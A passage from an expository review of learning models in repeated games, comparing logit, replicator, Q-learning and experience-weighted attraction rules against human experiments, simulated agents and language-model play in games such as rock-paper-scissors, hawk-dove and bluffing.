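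Mäs and Helbing could test such a prediction because it concerned the first few dozen rounds. Players start on their favourite colours, and each has two neighbours of each type. With a bonus of 1, keeping the favourite earns 3 and changing earns 2. With a bonus of 3, the payoffs are 5 and 2. In both versions, error-free players would keep their favourites forever. The estimated precision was 1.5 per unit of payoff, which implies an error rate of 18 per cent when an error lowers the payoff by 1 and 1.1 per cent when it lowers it by 3. A group of 20 would therefore make three or four errors in the first round with the small bonus, and about one error every five rounds with the large one. Two neighbouring errors can start a chain of best responses that turns the whole network one colour, but only with the small bonus. As the logit model predicted, all three groups with the small bonus moved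 to a single colour, and all three with the large bonus stayed mixed.

### Winning, losing and tying

In the coordination experiments, players had enough information to find a best response. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) studied players who saw only their own match. Sixty groups of six played 300 rounds with random partners. A loss scored 0, a tie 1, and a win 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group. The analysis leaves out one group whose members rarely changed their choice.

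After a win, players most often repeated their choice. After a loss, when a win was worth 2 or more, they most often switched to the option that would have beaten their opponent. For example, a player whose rock had lost to paper tended to choose scissors next. Copying predicts that this player would choose paper, the winner's choice. Reinforcement can explain why winners repeat, but a loss pays nothing, so reinforcement predicts no particular move after it. A noisy best response to the last opponent's choice fits both reactions.

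An extreme version of these habits shows how they make a group rotate. Suppose that winners always repeat, losers always move to what would have beaten their opponent, and players who tie choose at random. Then every decisive match involving rock puts exactly one player on paper in the next round. If rock met paper, the winner stays on paper. If rock met scissors, the loser moves to paper. For a large group with shares r, p and s, the next round's shares are

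r′ = s(1 − s) + Q/3, p′ = r(1 − r) + Q/3, s′ = p(1 − p) + Q/3,

where Q = r² + p² + s² is the fraction of matches that tie. A group with 40 per cent rock, 30 per cent paper and 30 per cent scissors moves to 32, 35 and 32 per cent, and then to 33, 33 and 34. The surplus passes from rock to paper to scissors, although nobody has seen the state of the group. It also shrinks to about a third of its size each round, so a large group would settle, but chance keeps creating new surpluses in a group of six. Losers who copied the winner would turn the group in the same direction, so the rotation alone could not have ruled out copying.

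Wang and colleagues measured how often players repeated or changed their choice after each result and put these frequencies into a model of six players. They compared this model with one in which a player's next choice depends on the last choice but not on its result.

| Points for a win | Observed laps per round | Model with results | Model without results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.0050 |
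| 2 | 0.027 | 0.026 | −0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.030 | −0.0024 |
| 9 | 0.022 | 0.018 | −0.0075 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.017 | −0.0081 |

Including the result of a player's last match cuts the average error from 0.029 to 0.002 laps a round. The model uses six measured frequencies, while the logit model has one free parameter. Those frequencies come from the same rounds whose rotation the model reproduces, so this is not a forecast. But the calculation does not force the calculated and observed rotation to agree, so their agreement means that players' reactions to their own last match are enough to produce the cycles. With each group's own frequencies, the model also reproduces much of the variation between groups, which the logit model cannot do with a single λ.

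Neither equation readily explains why a larger prize did not make play rotate faster. With payoffs measured in points, play should rotate 91 times as fast with a prize of 100 as with a prize of 1.1. The experimenters reduced the cash value of a point as the prize rose, so with payoffs measured in money the predicted ratio is only about 1.9, if the speed and precision parameters stay the same. Observed rotation slowed slightly as the prize rose, but the change was not statistically significant.

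### Simulating groups from individual rules

A more general test is to estimate a rule from individual choices and then simulate players who use it. In *Coordination on Networks*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) found that players in a network did not follow a pure best-response rule, and that simulations agreed with the laboratory results once the simulated players used the rule people had followed.

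Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021), in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, used a logit rule based on regret. Their 274 subjects kept the same partner for 50 periods at a time. For each action, the screen showed one of two figures. The average display gave what the action had earned when the player used it. The counterfactual display gave what it would have earned in the periods when the player had used their current action. Regret is the figure for another action minus the figure for the current one. A player now using j switches to k with probability

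Δt · e^(βr(j,k)) / Σₗ e^(βr(j,l)),

where r is regret and the regret for keeping j is zero. At Δt = 1 this is ordinary logit choice, and smaller values add inertia.

In a hawk-dove game, Δt was between 0.33 and 0.60. At 0.48, a player with no regret either way switches 24 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without inertia. In a three-action game with a cycle of best responses, Δt was at least 0.97, which means almost no inertia. Inertia therefore varies between games, and researchers cannot apply an estimate from one game to another.

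Friedman and colleagues then simulated 500 pairs for 400 periods, using estimates from sessions in which players saw neither the payoff matrix nor their partner's actions. The table compares the hawk-dove simulations with the last 30 periods of the laboratory games.

| Display | Source | Both hawk | One of each | Both dove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Laboratory | 12% | 49% | 39% |
| Average | Simulation | 7% | 35% | 58% |
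| Counterfactual | Laboratory | 7% | 85% | 7% |
| Counterfactual | Simulation | 2% | 96% | 2% |

The simulations correctly show that the counterfactual display leads pairs to split into a hawk and a dove, while the average display leads many more pairs to both play dove. However, they exaggerate both tendencies. In the three-action game, where players earn nothing if their actions match, real pairs matched 21 per cent of the time with the average display and 15 per cent with the counterfactual one, but simulated pairs almost never did. The simulations ran longer than the laboratory games, which may explain some of the difference. They also used the same β for everyone, so no simulated player responded only weakly.

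The rule failed when hawk-dove players had full information and the counterfactual display. The estimate of β was −1.42, as if players preferred the action they would have regretted. Both partners played dove 58 per cent of the time in these sessions because they were cooperating rather than maximizing their current payoff.

### Inertia, memory and differences between people

These data call for a rule in which people often repeat themselves, respond to past results and differ from one another. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho's experience-weighted attraction model, published in 1999, supplies the memory. Each player keeps a score Aⱼ for every strategy, called its attraction, and updates it after each round:

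Aⱼ(t) = [φN(t − 1)Aⱼ(t − 1) + wⱼuⱼ(t)] / N(t), with N(t) = ρN(t − 1) + 1.

Here uⱼ is what strategy j earned or would have earned, φ sets how slowly old payoffs fade, and N measures accumulated experience. The weight wⱼ is 1 for the strategy the player used and δ for the others. The player then chooses by the logit rule, using attractions instead of current payoffs. The model is a form of reinforcement learning when δ = 0, and belief learning when δ = 1 and ρ = φ.

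How much the extra parameters help depends on the game and on what the screen displays. Cason and colleagues estimated δ at zero in the game with the Dumb strategy, so payoffs from unchosen strategies did not improve the fit there. Friedman and colleagues' subjects readily used such payoffs when the screen displayed them. Without full information, the estimate of β in hawk-dove was 2.90 with the counterfactual display and 0.51 with the average display. In the three-action game, the estimates were 1.71 and 0.88.

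Differences between people are easy to mistake for memory. In the second version of the game that Lim and Neary studied, a player who had just made an error made another 46 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent after a best response. They interpret this as a sign that errors were intentional. But if one player in a group of 20 erred 72 per cent of the time and the other 19 erred about 2 per cent of the time, all without memory, the overall error rate would be 5.7 per cent, as in the data, and an error would follow an error 46 per cent of the time. Researchers who fitted the same parameters to everyone would attribute this pattern to inertia or memory, so they need to estimate each person's error rate before adding either to a model.

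## Artificial agents

Simulated agents are easier to interpret than people because the researcher writes their learning rule. If the play of many such agents consistently departs from an equation, the approximation used to derive the equation must be inaccurate. Much of this work uses Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action earns.

### From Q-learning to an equation

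The agent holds a value Qᵢ for each action i. After choosing i and receiving a payoff r, it adds α(r − Qᵢ) to Qᵢ, where α is the learning rate. It chooses each action with probability xᵢ proportional to exp(Qᵢ/T). The temperature T is the noise level, 1/λ.

Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, derive the limiting equation step by step. Suppose that α is small and that the agent updates every value at once, using the average payoff uᵢ that each action earns against current play. Then dQᵢ/dt = α(uᵢ − Qᵢ). Exponential choice implies that ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = λ(Qᵢ − Qⱼ), so

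d/dt ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = α[λ(uᵢ − uⱼ) − ln(xᵢ/xⱼ)].

For a single action this becomes

dxᵢ/dt = αλxᵢ[uᵢ − ū] − αxᵢ[ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ].

The first term is the replicator equation at speed αλ. The second term pulls the probabilities towards equality. It arises because older payoffs count for less in the values, and Garrido-Merchán compares it to mutation. An agent that added up its payoffs without discounting old ones would follow the replicator equation alone. Abdelraouf and colleagues write the replicator equation in this way. Play stops changing when ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = λ(uᵢ − uⱼ) for every pair of actions, which is a logit equilibrium.

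The table applies the equation to the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, λ = 1 and two agents that cooperate equally often. The rates are per 1/α rounds. The last column gives the logit dynamic with a = 1 for comparison.

| Chance of cooperating | Replicator term | Pull towards equality | Net change | Logit dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.171 | −0.198 | −0.369 | −0.770 |
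| 0.50 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.318 |
| 0.227 | −0.215 | +0.215 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.050 | +0.140 | +0.090 | +0.209 |

The two equations have the same rest point but approach it at different speeds. Near a rest point, they have the same linear form, so the threshold for cycles in Ua is still about 0.18.

Kianercy and Galstyan show that lasting cycles are impossible at any positive temperature in games with two players and two actions. They believe that the cycles described in an earlier report on such games were actually slow convergence.

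### When agents update only what they chose

Ordinary Q-learning updates only the value of the action just played, so it updates rarely played actions less often. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) traces the limiting equation to a 2003 derivation by Karl Tuyls and colleagues, who implicitly assumed that all actions are updated equally. Michael Kaisers and Tuyls identified the problem in 2010, but they changed the algorithm to match the equation. Their frequency-adjusted version takes larger steps for actions the agent seldom chooses.

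Another remedy is to let agents play a large batch of rounds between updates, as the derivation in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) assumes. According to Goll and colleagues, the equation matches simulations well when each batch contains about 1,000 to 10,000 plays, but not with smaller batches. Most laboratory sessions are too short for even one such batch.

Goll and colleagues simulated ordinary Q-learning in the same prisoner's dilemma, with λ = 1 and α = 0.01. The agents also took future payoffs into account by adding their highest current value, multiplied by a discount factor γ, to each payoff received. Under equal updating, γ has no effect on choice because it raises every value by the same amount. The limiting equation therefore predicts that both agents will be cooperating 22.7 per cent of the time within a few hundred rounds, regardless of γ or where they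 start.

| γ | Initial chances of cooperating | Simulated play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Various | Takes a different path but ends near 22.7 per cent |
| 0.8 | 0.50 and 0.48 | One agent almost always defects until about round 70,000, then both oscillate indefinitely |
| 0.8 | 0.90 and 0.70 | Both cooperate for about two million rounds, then one almost always defects, then both oscillate |

The long phases come from outdated values. Suppose the second agent almost always defects, while the first cooperates 27 per cent of the time. The second agent's values should then approach 10.4 for defecting and 9.1 for cooperating, which would make it cooperate about a fifth of the time. But all values start near zero, and the value of cooperating rises only when the agent cooperates. If that value has reached 3, the agent cooperates about once in 1,600 rounds, and each time the value moves only 1 per cent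 of the way to its target.

When the value catches up, the second agent cooperates more and the first agent earns more. The first agent mostly defects, so its value for defecting rises fastest and it stops cooperating. The agents have now switched roles, and the process repeats.

Goll and colleagues reproduced these patterns with an equation that multiplies each action's update by the probability of choosing that action. This equation has the same rest point, but at these settings the point becomes unstable when γ exceeds about 0.75. The long phases of apparent cooperation did not occur when all values started high.

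This failure is relevant to human data because equal updating corresponds to δ = 1 in the experience-weighted attraction model, whereas Cason and colleagues estimated δ to be zero in the game with the Dumb strategy. For such players, the limiting equation may give the correct rest point but wrongly predict whether play reaches it.

### Language models in repeated games

Language models do not offer the same advantage, because nobody writes down their rule for choosing. Their weights normally stay fixed during a session, so they can adjust only by responding to the history of play in the prompt.

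Few studies seem to fit either equation to repeated play by language models. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) and *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) instead apply the replicator equation to the average payoffs that different types of agent earn against each other. This shows which types would spread if success determined their numbers, but not how any agent changed its choices.

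The closest example for logit choice is *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026). In February 2026, Pechon-Elkins and Chun had seven language models play each other in several games, including a ten-round bluffing game and a 15-round prisoner's dilemma. For comparison, *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, September 2026) fitted logit choice to 144 different two-by-two games, each played once, so the agents had no chance to learn during play.

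| Source | Game | Rounds | Fitted λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pechon-Elkins and Chun | Bluffing | 10 | GPT-4o-mini 1.11, Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.85, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.77, DeepSeek V3 0.62, Claude Haiku 4.5 0.53 |
| Pechon-Elkins and Chun | Prisoner's dilemma | 15 | 0 for all six language models with usable data |
| Ferraz and colleagues | 144 two-by-two games | 1 | Qwen2.5 2.04, Qwen2.5-Instruct 1.92, Llama-3.1-Instruct 1.89, GPT-OSS-120B 0.87, people 0.91 |

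The two studies use different payoff units, so only values within the same row are comparable. For the bluffing game, Pechon-Elkins and Chun also calculated payoffs from an earlier theoretical version of the game, whose payoffs differ from those the agents faced. They warn against treating their λ as a measure of rationality.

The agents cooperated in 89 to 95 per cent of rounds, well above the 50 per cent that λ = 0 predicts, so the zero estimates do not mean that they chose at random. The payoff measure in the fit gives cooperation little credit for its effect on later rounds, so defecting usually scores higher. No positive λ can then explain frequent cooperation, and the search for λ stopped at zero. The same mismatch between measured payoffs and behaviour produced the negative estimate for human pairs who cooperated in hawk-dove.

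### Habit or learning

Several results suggest that the positive estimates mainly describe habits the agents acquired in training. In the bluffing game, a fixed bluffing rate for each language model predicted new choices at least as well as logit equilibrium did. The wording of the instructions also mattered more than a payoff-based rule would predict. When GPT-4o-mini held a low value, it bluffed 8 per cent of the time under the original wording and 65 to 67 per cent of the time under two rewordings with the same incentives. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near 59 per cent under every wording.

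The first version of the study reported that bluffing converged on a theoretical target. Pechon-Elkins and Chun later found that their software had recorded a fixed, honest move whenever a language model returned an empty answer. In the valid answers, the bluffing rate did not steadily approach equilibrium. It was 57 per cent in the first two rounds and 64, 60, 48 and 52 per cent in later pairs of rounds.

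In the one-round games, a high λ cannot come from practice during the session. Ferraz and colleagues generated the answers deterministically, so their λ describes how choices varied across games and presentations rather than random variation in repeated choices. Qwen2.5 and its instruction-tuned version made the same choice in 96 per cent of matched cases, which suggests that this pattern of choices was present before instruction tuning. A low λ does not necessarily indicate poor play. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest estimated λ but chose the theoretically recommended action most often, because it did so even when the payoff advantage was small.

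In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested newer language models in November 2026, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model played matching pennies once per conversation, with different prizes. In equilibrium the row player chooses each option half the time, even if one option's prize rises. When that prize was eight times the base amount, the six models chose the option with the larger prize in 95 to 99.7 per cent of answers, close to the 96 per cent that Goeree and Holt had found among people. Such averages can hide a failure to randomize. Across two of the three prize ratios, Gemma 4 gave the same answer all 40 times to 65 of 72 versions of the row player's prompt.

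Foster also multiplied every prize by ten, and no language model's average share moved by more than 4.4 percentage points. With unchanged beliefs about its opponent and a fixed λ per dollar, a logit player that chose an option 60 per cent of the time would choose it 98 per cent of the time after such an increase. The prizes were hypothetical, but the result gives little support for applying a λ estimated at one payoff scale to another. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that Mistral Large defected more at higher stakes, as the logit rule predicts, while GPT-4o became more selfish at lower ones.

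### Adjustment over rounds

A learning model can fit well even when an agent hardly learns. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, studied 150 rounds of an inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work and an employer, here a computer algorithm, chooses whether to inspect. Of the several learning models they compared, reinforcement learning with logit choice, which is close to Q-learning, best fit DeepSeek's chat model and GPT-4.1 under ordinary prompts.

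When Sohail and colleagues simulated the fitted models, however, reinforcement learning predicted that DeepSeek would work in 66 per cent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 59 per cent, but they actually worked in 1.4 and 4.8 per cent. Both agents almost always repeated the same choice. A learning model can predict this repetition one round at a time without explaining why it persists. The 67 human participants worked in 34 per cent of rounds, and their best-fitting model predicted 35 per cent. That model assumes that players anticipate how their own choices will affect the opponent, which both the replicator and logit equations rule out.

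When a prompt required GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's choice first, it switched in 70 per cent of rounds instead of 4 per cent and earned about as much as people did. GPT-5 matched human earnings without this instruction.

Other measurements range from no adjustment to very fast reactions. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) found no trend over 15 auction rounds. In the first-price auction, the average bidding deviation was 0.2523 in the first five rounds and 0.2524 in the last five. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that 78 to 91 per cent of choices in a 100-round task without an opponent matched a strategy based on the latest outcome, a much stronger recency effect than in people. In Q-learning terms, this suggests a high learning rate, for which the small-step equation is unreliable.

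The clearest evidence of learning during play comes from rock-paper-scissors. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had language models play 300-round games against 15 computer opponents with exploitable patterns, and compared them with 411 people. Against the simpler opponents, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 approached the best possible win rate sooner than people, while GPT-OSS-120B won less often as the game went on. An automated search produced short programs that predicted choices better than an extended experience-weighted attraction model. The programs for the three stronger language models tracked how an opponent's next move depended on earlier moves, whereas the program for people tracked only how often the opponent made each move.

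Neither equation includes this kind of pattern-finding or the number of rounds remaining. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) includes the remaining rounds in a model based on agents' written reasoning.

Researchers could separate habit from learning by estimating λ in early and late rounds, then repeating the late rounds with the history removed from the prompt. A λ that stayed the same would indicate habit, while one that rose during play and fell without the history would indicate learning.
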